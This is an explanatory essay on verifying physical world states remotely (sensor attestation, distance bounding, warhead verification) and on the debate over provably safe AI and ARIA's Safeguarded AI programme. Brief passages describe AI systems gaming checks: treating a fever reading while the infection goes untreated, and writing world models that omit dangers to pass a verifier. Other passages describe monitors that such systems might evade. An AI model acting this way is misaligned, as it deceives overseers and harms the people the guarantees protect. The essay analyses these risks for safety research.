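Many sensors send their readings through a cheap processor whose software an intruder can replace. Remote attestation can detect the replacement. The inspector sends a random number, and a protected routine on the processor returns an authentication code computed from that number, the contents of memory and a secret key. If the memory contains the wrong program, the code is wrong. But the right program could sit unused in memory while another one produces the reading.

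De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues (2019), in *A Verified Architecture for Proofs of Execution on Remote Devices*, closed this gap with a small hardware module that watches the processor:

1. The inspector sends a new random number and specifies which program should run.
2. When the program starts at its first instruction, the module sets a one-bit flag to 1. No software can write to this flag.
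3. The module resets the flag to 0 if anything interrupts the program, or if anything tampers with the program, its output or the random number before the proof is finished.
4. The attestation routine computes a code from the program, the output, the random number and the flag. The inspector, who also has the key, computes what the code should be with the flag at 1, and compares.

A model checker verified the module, and a security proof shows that forging a result would require breaking the underlying cryptography. Together with the attestation system, the module adds about 16% more logic and 6% more registers to a very simple processor. Producing a proof takes up to 0.9 seconds.

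De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues used this approach to build a fire sensor that sends temperature and humidity readings to a fire department. They describe such devices as sensors that "cannot lie", even if an attacker controls all the software. They prove that the reported value came from the correct input port and that the expected program processed it. Their proof does not cover physical attacks.

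If someone holds a heater next to the thermometer, the sensor reports 70 °C with a valid proof even though there is no fire. A bag of ice could hide a real fire. An intruder could also replace the thermometer with a battery, and the proofs would remain valid. *Towards Remotely Verifiable Software Integrity in Resource-Constrained IoT Devices* (2024) describes the guarantee as authenticating data from its "birth", the point when it becomes digital. *Tiny-CFA* (2020) notes that the design does not by itself stop an attacker from exploiting a bug to hijack the program while it runs.

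Proofs of execution are still useful for the tank. An inspector who demands them would notice if the controller replaced the routine that converts voltage to centimetres, but not if it clamped the float.

More cryptography does not help with the clamp. Mayrhofer, Roland and colleagues (2025), in *An Architecture for Distributed Digital Identities in the Physical World*, designed a system that recognises people by their faces or other features and unlocks doors for them. They formally verified its protocol, but they explicitly assume that the sensors can detect spoofed readings, which is most of the difficulty.

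### Timing a reply

Physics limits what any device can do, however dishonest its owner is. Since nothing travels faster than light, a quick reply must come from nearby. If a reply arrives within one microsecond of the question, the signal has covered at most 300 m there and back, so the responder is at most 150 m away. In general,

distance ≤ c × (round-trip time − processing time) / 2,

where c is the speed of light.

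A dishonest device can seem closer than it is by computing its reply faster than the inspector expects. If the inspector allows one millisecond for a cryptographic calculation and the device finishes in 0.9, it gains 100 microseconds and can be 15 km further away than it seems. Stefan Brands and David Chaum solved this problem in 1993 with the first distance-bounding protocol. As Stajano, Wong and Christianson explain, the two sides prepare single-bit challenges and responses in advance, then exchange them as fast as the channel allows. A distant device can answer in time only by guessing each challenge before it arrives. It guesses right half the time, so it passes 20 rounds about once in a million attempts.

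The guarantee requires an accurate clock, because a timing error of one nanosecond shifts the measured distance by 15 cm. It also requires a radio or light signal, because a cheat can relay an ultrasonic signal by radio and make a distant device seem close. The protocol gives only an upper limit on distance and can't prove that a device is far away, because any device can delay its answer.

Accomplices are a more serious problem. Stajano and colleagues describe an immigration officer who questions a terrorist while a sympathetic citizen secretly supplies the correct answers. A distant device can likewise send its prepared responses to an accomplice who stands beside the inspector. Some protocols discourage this by making the prepared responses reveal the device's secret key, which would let the accomplice impersonate the device from then on. This might deter someone with a bank card, but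 it would not deter the tank's owner, who can copy the gauge's key to another box. Distance bounding therefore shows that *something with this key* is within 150 m, and the inspector has to assume that only the gauge has the key.

### A random signal in the controls

The owner could also replay earlier readings. Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli, two control engineers, proposed a test for this, now known as physical watermarking. The controller adds a small random signal to its commands, and a monitor checks whether the signal's effect appears in the readings.

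Suppose the controller randomly raises or lowers the planned inflow by 0.2 cm a second, and the measured rise each second has a random error of about 1 cm. Every second, the monitor multiplies this change (+0.2 or −0.2) by the part of the rise that the plan doesn't explain. These products average 0.2², or 0.04, if the readings are live, and zero if the readings come from a recording. After 400 seconds the average has a standard error of about 0.01, which is small enough to tell the two cases apart.

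The random signal makes the valve move more and the water slightly less steady. The test fails if the attacker can read the signal in time and add its expected effect to the recording. It also fails against the undetectable attacks described earlier, which modify live readings and so leave the watermark in place. A dishonest controller would already know the signal, so someone else would have to choose the signal and apply it to the tank through a separate valve.

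### Virtual proofs of reality

In 2015, Rührmair, Martinez-Hurtado and colleagues asked in *Virtual Proofs of Reality and their Physical Implementation* how an owner could prove a physical fact over a digital connection without a secret key or trusted sensor at the owner's site. They proposed that the inspector prepare a "witness object" and give it to the owner. This is usually a physical unclonable function, an object whose random structure is so complicated that nobody can copy it or predict its response to a new test.

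Before the owner can prove a temperature, the inspector puts a special chip at each temperature in turn, sends it random challenges and secretly records the responses. The owner then receives the chip. When the owner later claims that the chip is at 43 °C, the inspector sends challenges from her list for 43 °C, compares the answers with the recorded responses and deletes the used entries.

Rührmair and colleagues tested one chip with a million challenges at 13 temperatures from 27 to 75 °C. At least 3.1% of the responses differed between any two temperatures, and at most 1.4% were unstable when they repeated the measurements at a single temperature. This margin is narrow but workable, since with 2,000 challenges the inspector should expect at most 28 wrong answers if the chip is at the claimed temperature and at least 62 if it is at another of the 13.

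Soldering in a battery no longer works as an attack, because a battery cannot produce the right responses. Using a heater still works, because the protocol proves only the temperature of the chip. An owner who wants to claim that a cold room is warm can put the chip in an oven. Rührmair and colleagues acknowledge that the proof concerns the witness object and that conclusions about its surroundings depend on the application.

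Their proof of distance uses two blocks of silicone filled with glass beads. A laser shines through both and produces a speckled pattern that depends on their relative position. The processed patterns differed by 36.3% on average when the distance changed, and by 8.7% when the researchers only removed the blocks and put them back. They claim a resolution of 0.13 micrometres, but this is probably a slip, because their reported measurements give 130 micrometres for a sideways shift and 5.45 mm for a shift along the beam.

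They could also prove that someone had destroyed an object, if it was the right kind. They coated a block of this type with a second layer of gelatin and beads. The owner first answers challenges for the coated block, then dissolves the coating and answers challenges for the block inside. For arbitrary objects, they think a proof of destruction is extremely difficult and perhaps impossible. An owner who presents a pile of ashes, for example, cannot show what the ashes used to be.

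### Inspecting a closed room by radio

In *Remote inspection of adversary-controlled environments*, Tobisch, Philippe and colleagues (2023) turned a whole room into a witness object. The room, a stand-in for a warhead store, was a steel container 6 m long with empty drums inside. They installed two antennas and 20 small mirrors, each with a motor that can turn it to 200 positions. A radio signal sent from one antenna to the other bounces around the container, so the received signal depends on the mirrors and on everything else inside.

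The inspector visits once, records the responses to a secret list of mirror settings and has the room sealed. From then on she sends settings over an ordinary connection, perhaps one a minute, and the host must return the measured response promptly. She can mix in settings that are not on her list, because the host can't tell which ones she can check.

Moving a drum by about 1 mm changed the response by more than the normal variation over four weeks (the mean plus three standard deviations). Moving it by 7.5 mm had as much effect as removing it.

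The host could cheat by predicting the responses and then emptying the room. Measuring every response in advance would take too long. Each of the 20 mirrors has at least 8 positions that the inspector can tell apart, which gives 8²⁰ settings, and measuring them all at 0.4 seconds each would take about 15 billion years. Tobisch and colleagues estimated that predicting the responses accurately by simulation would require a radio simulation a thousand times larger than the largest that supercomputers had run.

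Machine learning is the more realistic threat, since the host has the equipment and can collect examples all day. With a million examples, a neural network could not predict the responses of 16 to 20 mirrors well enough to break the scheme, but its error fell steadily as the training set grew. By extrapolation, 11 million examples would break the 20-mirror version, and a host could collect them in about eight weeks. This estimate is generous to the host, but arms control treaties last for years. If the trend from 16 to 20 mirrors continued, a 40-mirror version would take roughly eight years to break, though this goes far beyond what the researchers tested and doesn't account for better learning methods.

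The same approach works on a smaller scale. In *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025) pushed a needle 0.3 mm thick into a computer case at 250 positions. Their system detected every insertion when it used a very wide band of radio frequencies, but with a narrow band, which is easier to license, it missed 77% at one frequency. They also put a panel with 64 switchable reflectors inside the case. Changing the reflectors at random makes it hard for an attacker to cancel the needle's effect with a radio signal, because the attacker does not know what response to imitate.

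### Warheads, and the instruments that inspect them

A sealed room shows that nothing has moved, but an inspector may also want to know whether an object is a real warhead. The host will not let her see its design. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, describes how to compare the object with a reference warhead without revealing anything about either.

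Neutrons pass through an object onto an array of detectors, which would normally record an image that must stay secret. The host therefore preloads each array with the "negative" of the reference warhead's image. If the reference would add 3,000 counts at some point, the host preloads 2,000 there, so that the total is 5,000 at every point. A genuine item then produces a uniform image that contains no information, while an item that differs leaves a visible trace.

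A dishonest host could preload one array to suit a fake. To guard against this, the inspector chooses at random which array to use on the reference and which on the test item. A host who does this has an even chance of being caught in each round. Glaser (2015) puts the inspector's confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) demonstrates a version of the comparison in the laboratory, using detectors without electronics.

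The protocol shows only that two items match, so two identical fakes would pass. Someone has to find a genuine warhead to use as the reference. In the related scheme of *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, inspectors arrive unannounced at a missile base and select a weapon at random. The reasoning is that a country would not put fakes on its deployed missiles. This is a good argument, but it relies on an assumption about military behaviour that the neutron measurements do not test.

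The host may also have tampered with the measuring equipment. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, note that it has been difficult to show that modern electronics contain no hidden switches. They built a prototype around the 6502, an old processor with only about 4,200 transistors. Its designers could not have sabotaged it for this use because nobody had imagined the use yet.

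In *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems*, Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2024) instead test the whole instrument. Before handing over a gamma-ray detector, the inspector measures a harmless source 100 times under secret, randomly chosen settings. When the detector comes back, she repeats the sequence. The results should agree apart from random noise.

They tried this on two attacks. The first duplicates 10% of the detected gamma rays between 2 and 3 pm on the day of the inspection, so that the host can remove 10% of the nuclear material unnoticed. The settings the inspector varies include the detector's clock, so the malicious code sometimes ran during the test, and 38 of the 100 measurements crossed the alarm threshold. The second attack adjusts the total count towards the value a genuine warhead would give. Unusual settings also change the count, so they triggered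 the adjustment during the test. As a result, 70 measurements crossed the threshold.

An untampered detector also raised one false alarm at start-up in the second experiment, even though the researchers had doubled the threshold to allow for drift. A test with caesium would also miss a cleverer attack, in which the code ran only when the detector recognised uranium or plutonium. To catch it, the inspector would need to test with weapons material, which is much less convenient.

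A detector already in the field has no trusted baseline. In *Inter-detector differential fuzz testing for tamper detection in gamma spectrometers*, Li, Vavrek and Peisert (2026) therefore compared detectors with a "golden copy" kept in the inspector's laboratory. They tested three detectors from two manufacturers, including one detector from 1985 or earlier, and the attacked measurements stood out clearly. But honest detectors also differed from one another, by an amount that depended on the settings, and the researchers identified the attack by eye. Their attack duplicated half of all gamma rays, so it is unclear whether the comparison would reveal an attack that duplicated only 10%.

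These tests check the sensor assumption directly, unlike the other methods in this section. They work because the inspector holds the instrument herself and knows what is in front of it.

### Which world states these methods can certify

| Method | What it can certify | What must be true already | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distance bounding | A device with a certain key is nearby | Nobody has copied the key or lent out its answers | Very fast electronics |
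| Physical watermarking | The readings are not a recording | The attacker does not know the random signal | Constant small disturbances |
| Virtual proof | A prepared object has a certain temperature or position | Nobody can copy or predict the object | Measuring it in every state beforehand |
| Radio inspection | Nothing in a sealed room has moved | The room was in order at the start, and nobody can model it | A site visit, and a new one after any legitimate change |
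| Warhead comparison | Two objects are the same | The reference is genuine | Several rounds with a neutron source |

Inspectors might conceivably be able to verify the water level in a tank, because the level is a single number that they can set to every value in advance. An inspector could fill the tank to each centimetre and record secret radio responses, as Rührmair and colleagues did with temperatures. An owner who later claimed 60 cm would have to produce the responses for 60 cm. Clamping the float would not help, because the radio waves reflect off the water itself. Foam or rust might stop the responses from matching, so the method would need testing.

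The protocols above work because physics or a recorded baseline makes a state harder to fake than to bring about. No comparable protocol is known for a state such as "the patient is well". A healthy body changes from hour to hour, so the inspector has no fixed arrangement to compare it with. Healthy people also differ from one another, which rules out comparison with a reference patient, and nobody can put a patient through every possible illness to record the responses. Existing protocols could establish that a certain wristband is in the room, or that a chip on the patient's skin is at 34 °C. But a system rewarded for a normal temperature could give a drug that lowers the fever and leaves the infection untreated. The reading would be authentic and accurate even though the patient was still ill.

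## Expert argument and surveys on guaranteed safe AI

No existing protocol can certify that a patient is well, yet some researchers want guarantees about even more complicated world states, such as "this AI system will not seriously harm anyone". The best-known proposal is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues. Developers mostly test AI systems for unsafe behaviour and correct what they find, but testing cannot cover every input or situation. Dalrymple and colleagues would require the developers of sufficiently risky systems to demonstrate safety to a high standard, as the makers of aircraft and nuclear plants must.

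*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a later defence by a contributor to the proposal, summarises the design. The AI system does not act on the world directly. Its outputs first pass through three components:

- The world model describes how the environment behaves, and predicts what would happen as a result of an output.
- The safety specification states what must be true of those results.
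- The verifier checks that the output meets the specification if the world model is right.

Suppose an AI system proposes to open the water tank's inlet for 15 seconds. According to the world model, the level is now between 40 and 50 cm and an open inlet raises it by 1 to 3 cm a second, so it will end up between 55 and 95 cm. The specification requires the water to stay below 100 cm, so the verifier approves. It would reject 30 seconds, because under the model the tank could then overflow.

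Each component can be more or less rigorous. A world model can make exact predictions, give probabilities, or state only limits for quantities that nobody can predict. The specification can be a single property or a set of candidate properties with probabilities. The defence distinguishes several kinds of proof that a verifier might produce, and places two of them on the proposal's numbered scale:

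| Kind of proof | Example |
| --- | --- |
| A statement is true or false | Two subsystems never run at the same time |
| A firm limit on a probability (levels 8 and 9) | The chance that a subsystem gets hotter than 15 °C is at most 1% |
| A calculation that approaches a correct limit (levels 6 and 7) | The computed risk becomes more trustworthy the longer the computer runs, but may be too low at any given moment |

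All of these proofs are relative to the world model, so any guarantee about the world has to come from that model. Suppose the verifier proves that the risk of harm is at most 1% if the model is right, but there is a 5% chance that the model leaves out something important. The total risk could then be about 6%. A better proof that lowers the 1% to 0.001% could still leave a total of about 5%. If the world model describes only the gauge and not the water, even a perfect proof guarantees only the gauge's readings.

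### Provably safe machines

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro made a stronger claim in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), whose subtitle calls such systems "the only path to controllable AGI" (artificial general intelligence). They argue that proofs can cover physical devices, such as DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, AI chips that provably work only in one place or for a limited time, and hardware that detects tampering and erases its secret keys.

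These examples differ in how much of the world the proof has to describe. "This machine never prints a sequence on the list" concerns the machine's output, while "this machine never prints anything harmful" also concerns human bodies. In later online comments, Omohundro describes the aim of protecting infrastructure against attacks by AI, which is closer to the first example. That protection would require, among other things, software without security holes and hardware that does not leak signals. An untrusted AI system could design a component and prove that it meets a specification, and a simple trusted program could check the proof before anyone used the component.

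The two critiques the defence names as most substantial are Hatfield-Dodds's talk and Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), which disputes both proposals in detail.

### Whether such proofs already exist

Dickson first argues that if proofs of physical safety were practical, some should exist already, because a proof that a drone can't hurt anyone, for example, would be worth a great deal of money. Dickson knows of none for any engineered system in the physical world. Engineers did use a formal tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but they proved only that the program would run as designed, and nothing about the landing itself. Mars missions have failed about half the time, and by one estimate that Dickson cites, software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would have reduced the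 failure rate from about 50% to 40%.

Dickson's claim is too strong if a conditional theorem counts as a guarantee about the world. The robot proofs by Mitsch and colleagues are about actual distances, and the proofs for ACAS X are about actual aircraft. But the premises of those theorems, such as a location error of at most 10 cm, come from measurement. If a guarantee must have no unproved premise about the physical world, Dickson is right that none exists, and none ever will.

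The defence is that Dickson offers a false choice between certainty and mere estimates. A proved limit of 1% on the failure rate lies between the two and would be very useful to a regulator. This answers the complaint that the proposal promises a failure rate of zero, but it does not supply the missing examples.

Omohundro accepts that the rarity of formal methods is some evidence of serious obstacles, but expects AI to make these methods both more necessary and much cheaper. He says several experts expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human with a PhD by 2026. That forecast has held up well, and the proofs that Anthropic and Theorem produced for 123 software libraries are a practical example. Dickson also expected AI to help with proofs, but doubted whether it would help with models and specifications before it was too late. Proofs about software do little to resolve that doubt.

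### Models of biology and society

Dickson next argues that biology and society have no complete set of symbolic rules from which to prove anything. The main example is the DNA synthesizer. Dickson says that to predict exactly how a new virus would affect someone, a computer would have to simulate the virus and the whole body, with its 36 trillion cells, over several years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. Misinformation looks even harder to handle, because a chatbot's answer might end up in a private email or a political speech, and a genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context.

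Omohundro first replies that people do know the rules. He says that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together account for everything in ordinary experience, and that each branch of engineering has its own formal models at a larger scale. Even if the claim about physics is entirely true, it helps little here, because nobody can derive the course of an infection from the equations for particles. Engineers' models of steel or water also depend heavily on measurements of those materials, and engineers add safety margins for what the models omit. Fundamental physics does set some limits that no device can evade, such as the speed of light in distance bounding, but it sets no such limit on how much harm a virus can do.

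His reply about simulation is better. Simulating a system is only one way to prove something about it, and his example is a harmonic oscillator, such as a weight on a spring. If x is the weight's distance from its resting point, v its speed, m its mass and k the stiffness of the spring, the weight obeys

m x″ = −k x.

The energy ½mv² + ½kx² therefore never changes. A weight released from rest at 10 cm starts with energy ½k · 10², so ½kx² can never exceed that amount, and the weight never moves further than 10 cm from its resting point. This holds for all time, and proving it doesn't require calculating the weight's path. The proof that the robot can always brake before the wall works in much the same way.

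So Dickson is wrong that only a complete simulation could establish safety. But the short proof works because one simple equation describes the spring. Nobody knows a comparable equation for a patient with an unfamiliar virus, or a quantity that stays constant as long as the patient survives.

Omohundro also points out that people can design a system so that its safety is easy to verify, just as a programmer can avoid code that is hard to analyse. This seems right for machines. If foam in a tank makes the gauge unreliable, for example, the owner can install an inlet that fills the tank gently. The approach does not work for the parts of the world that nobody designed, including the people the guarantee is supposed to protect.

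### Conservative models

The defence relies most on the idea that a world model can be incomplete without being false. Its example is a model containing only the claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. If the claim is true, a proof can use it, even though the model does not predict whether the temperature will be 20 or 45. Researchers call such a model a sound overapproximation, because it allows everything that can happen and probably some things that can't. The tank model above is one, since it allows any rise from 1 to 3 cm a second.

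A model can also leave out detail. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in simulation, where the contact between the ball and the bat's soft rubber was the hardest part to model. The engineers represented the rubber with three extra springs, which was good enough for the robot to beat beginners but not advanced players. The defence acknowledges that nobody has certified how large the error from this simplification can be. The robot is therefore evidence that simple models can work well, but not an example of a guarantee.

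Conservative models are an answer to Dickson's argument when their limits are both true and narrow enough to be useful. A model of a virus that left open everything biologists don't understand could not rule out that almost any new sequence is deadly, so the verifier would approve almost nothing. Narrower limits would let it approve more, but biologists would first have to show that those limits are true.

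A narrower specification avoids some of this difficulty. The synthesizer could refuse every sequence that closely resembles a pathogen on a list. Programmers could prove that the software applies this rule, and the proof would deal only with sequences, not human bodies. The claim that the rule prevents harm would also assume that every dangerous sequence resembles something on the list, and that nobody will order harmless-looking fragments and join them. Researchers have already assembled a horsepox virus from synthesized fragments. Such a machine would still be well worth having, because it would stop anyone who simply ordered a listed virus.

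The word "sound" also obscures the fact that a conservative statement can be false. "The gauge is within 5 cm of the true level" is conservative in that it doesn't specify the exact error, but it is false when the gauge sticks. Allowing a wider error makes such a statement more likely to be true, but no theorem about the model can show that the margin is wide enough. The defence's conclusion explicitly depends on getting the model right. A further argument in the defence is that every approach to AI safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that in this one they are at least written down. Writing them down is a real advantage, provided somebody then tests them.

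### Missing data about the starting state

Even a perfect set of rules needs a description of the starting state. To show how hard that is to obtain, Dickson cites a map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, which Google scientists finished in 2024. The map took years to make and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, mapping a whole brain would produce more than a million petabytes, and the map would show only the brain's structure at one moment.

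The defence answers this argument most convincingly. An exact prediction needs complete data, but a guarantee usually needs only a limit. In the tank example, the verifier approved 15 seconds of filling without knowing whether the water started at 40 or 50 cm. Greater uncertainty does shorten the time it can approve, to at most a third of a second if the level could be anywhere from 0 to 99 cm. Somebody also has to establish the range by measurement, so the owner must still decide whether to believe the gauge.

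How quickly uncertainty grows also matters. For the tank, an initial error of 10 cm is still 10 cm an hour later. In weather or a stock market, small initial differences can lead to very different outcomes, so a limit that is useful for an hour may be useless for a month.

### Monitors and short guarantees

The defence against a wrong world model would be a runtime monitor and a more cautious backup controller, much as in ModelPlex. Guarantees can also cover a limited period, after which the system shuts down unless the verifier has approved it again. In the black-box Simplex architecture, the verifier only has to show, over as few as two time steps, that the backup could still bring the system to safety, rather than that the main controller is safe indefinitely.

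This is a good answer to Dickson's complaint that guarantees will hold only over short periods, as long as the system can quickly reach a safe state, as a tank controller can by shutting the inlet. A laboratory that has released a virus has no such state because it cannot take the virus back, and the first sign that the model was wrong might be patients falling ill weeks later.

Like any monitor, this one would miss faults that leave the readings as predicted. It would also need a sensor that the AI system cannot reach, and for a powerful system with internet access, working out what it cannot reach may be as hard as the original problem.

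### Whether the proof describes this machine

Dickson's last argument is that a proof describes a design, but a buyer needs to know that the actual machine matches it, with no manufacturing defects or hidden switches. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet can't even look at the machine running it. Dickson concludes that proofs about physical systems would need intensive and continuous inspection, which undermines the proposal's claim that anyone could check them independently.

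Critics and supporters of the proposal have come to largely agree on this point. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's May 2026 plan for a British research programme, lists as an open problem how an outsider can know that a proof is about the system in question and not another one. Inspectors' methods for warheads and sealed rooms offer partial answers, but they require a visit, a recorded baseline or a reference object. Tegmark and Omohundro's key-erasing hardware would reveal tampering after an inspection, but it depends on tamper sensors that nobody can fool.

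### The Safeguarded AI programme in 2026

Safeguarded AI is the largest test of these ideas described here. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has run the programme since mid-2024 and plans to finish it at the end of 2027. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper", a verified layer that checks what the AI does.

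Ammann, the programme director, describes two changes to the programme. AI progressed faster than ARIA had expected, so the programme moved £18 million from fine-tuning AI models to building tools for formal modelling and proof. International agreement on gatekeepers also began to seem less likely to come in time, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, for example by securing software and critical infrastructure.

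One part of the work is a common mathematical language for systems that combine software, physical motion, chance and neural networks. To support conservative models, the language must also express uncertainty to which nobody can assign a probability. A specification might then limit how much an action raises the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. For the tank, it could require that opening the inlet add at most 0.1% to the risk of an overflow.

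The programme is also betting on certificates, mathematical objects that are hard to find but easy to check. The energy of the weight on the spring is a simple example. For a neural network that controls a power grid, a person is unlikely to find a suitable formula by hand, so an AI system would search for one and a small trusted program would check it. The check uses a model of the grid, so it can't detect a power line that the model omits.

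Ammann names grid balancing, supply chains and clinical trial design as fields that could benefit by hundreds of millions of pounds a year. These benefits are still goals, and the first applications are in cybersecurity. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes one of them, a project called Keystone with collaborators at Imperial College London and the Swiss university EPFL. Keystone aims to build software for running large language models, with machine-checked proofs of the software's key properties. One concern is that a fault could break the separation between customers whose queries share a processor. A proof that rules this out would be valuable, but it would not cover whether the model's answers are true or what people do with them.

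Cybersecurity is a sensible choice because AI has made attacks a more urgent problem and a program's environment is comparatively easy to describe. But this choice also means the programme's first results will provide little evidence about the hardest part of Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal, building a trustworthy model of a physical or social environment.

### What expert opinion can settle

Dickson and the defence agree that every guarantee is relative to a model and that models are imperfect. The defence claims only that the approach deserves serious investment, while Dickson denies that it will give strong protection against the main AI threats in the near term. These claims could both be true. Their real disagreement is over how soon people, with help from AI, can build models that are sound and also precise enough to permit useful actions.

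Surveys of formal methods researchers, such as one by Sarma, Steratore, Bhatt and Irving in 2026, are suited to some parts of that question. The respondents know how much work a proof takes and which tools are ready for use, but virologists would be better judges of whether a model of an infection leaves out a dangerous possibility. People who stayed in formal methods may also be more hopeful about them than equally informed people who left.

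Forecasts about AI should have wide margins of error. Ammann says ARIA underestimated the pace of progress within two years, even though its staff were following the subject closely. No survey can establish that a particular gauge is within 5 cm of the true level, because that requires measuring the level directly, for example with a dipstick.

### After proofs become cheap

Keles observes that, because AI can now write proofs in bulk, the question has shifted from how to prove a given property of a system to which properties can be proved at all. The answer is often limited by what people have managed to specify. *Specifications Don't Exist*, a 2025 Galois essay by Mike Dodds, makes this complaint.

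Some specifications are hard to write even when the whole environment is digital. Suppose the owner of an AI agent wants to prove that nothing the agent sends over the internet will damage another computer. A precise specification would need a model of every computer the agent might contact, including undiscovered bugs. The owner could instead prove that the agent contacts only three approved servers. That is easy to state and check, but the restriction prevents most of the useful things the agent might do.

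Ammann likewise expects that, as AI systems take over the search for proofs, people will mainly need to trust the specifications and the assumptions around them. Part of the programme therefore aims to help people review these, for example by showing them edge cases and hidden assumptions. An AI system could propose that the tank's model include foam, rain and a stuck float. This would help because designers often overlook the exception that matters.

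It is riskier to let the system that needs approval also write the world model. Leaving a danger out of the model makes the proof easier, so a system rewarded for passing the verifier would tend to produce models that omit dangers, even if it had no other reason to deceive anyone. The verifier would not detect the omissions, because each proof would be correct relative to its model. A separate team would have to test the model against measurements that the system had not chosen and could not alter, and making proofs easier to produce would not make this testing easier.
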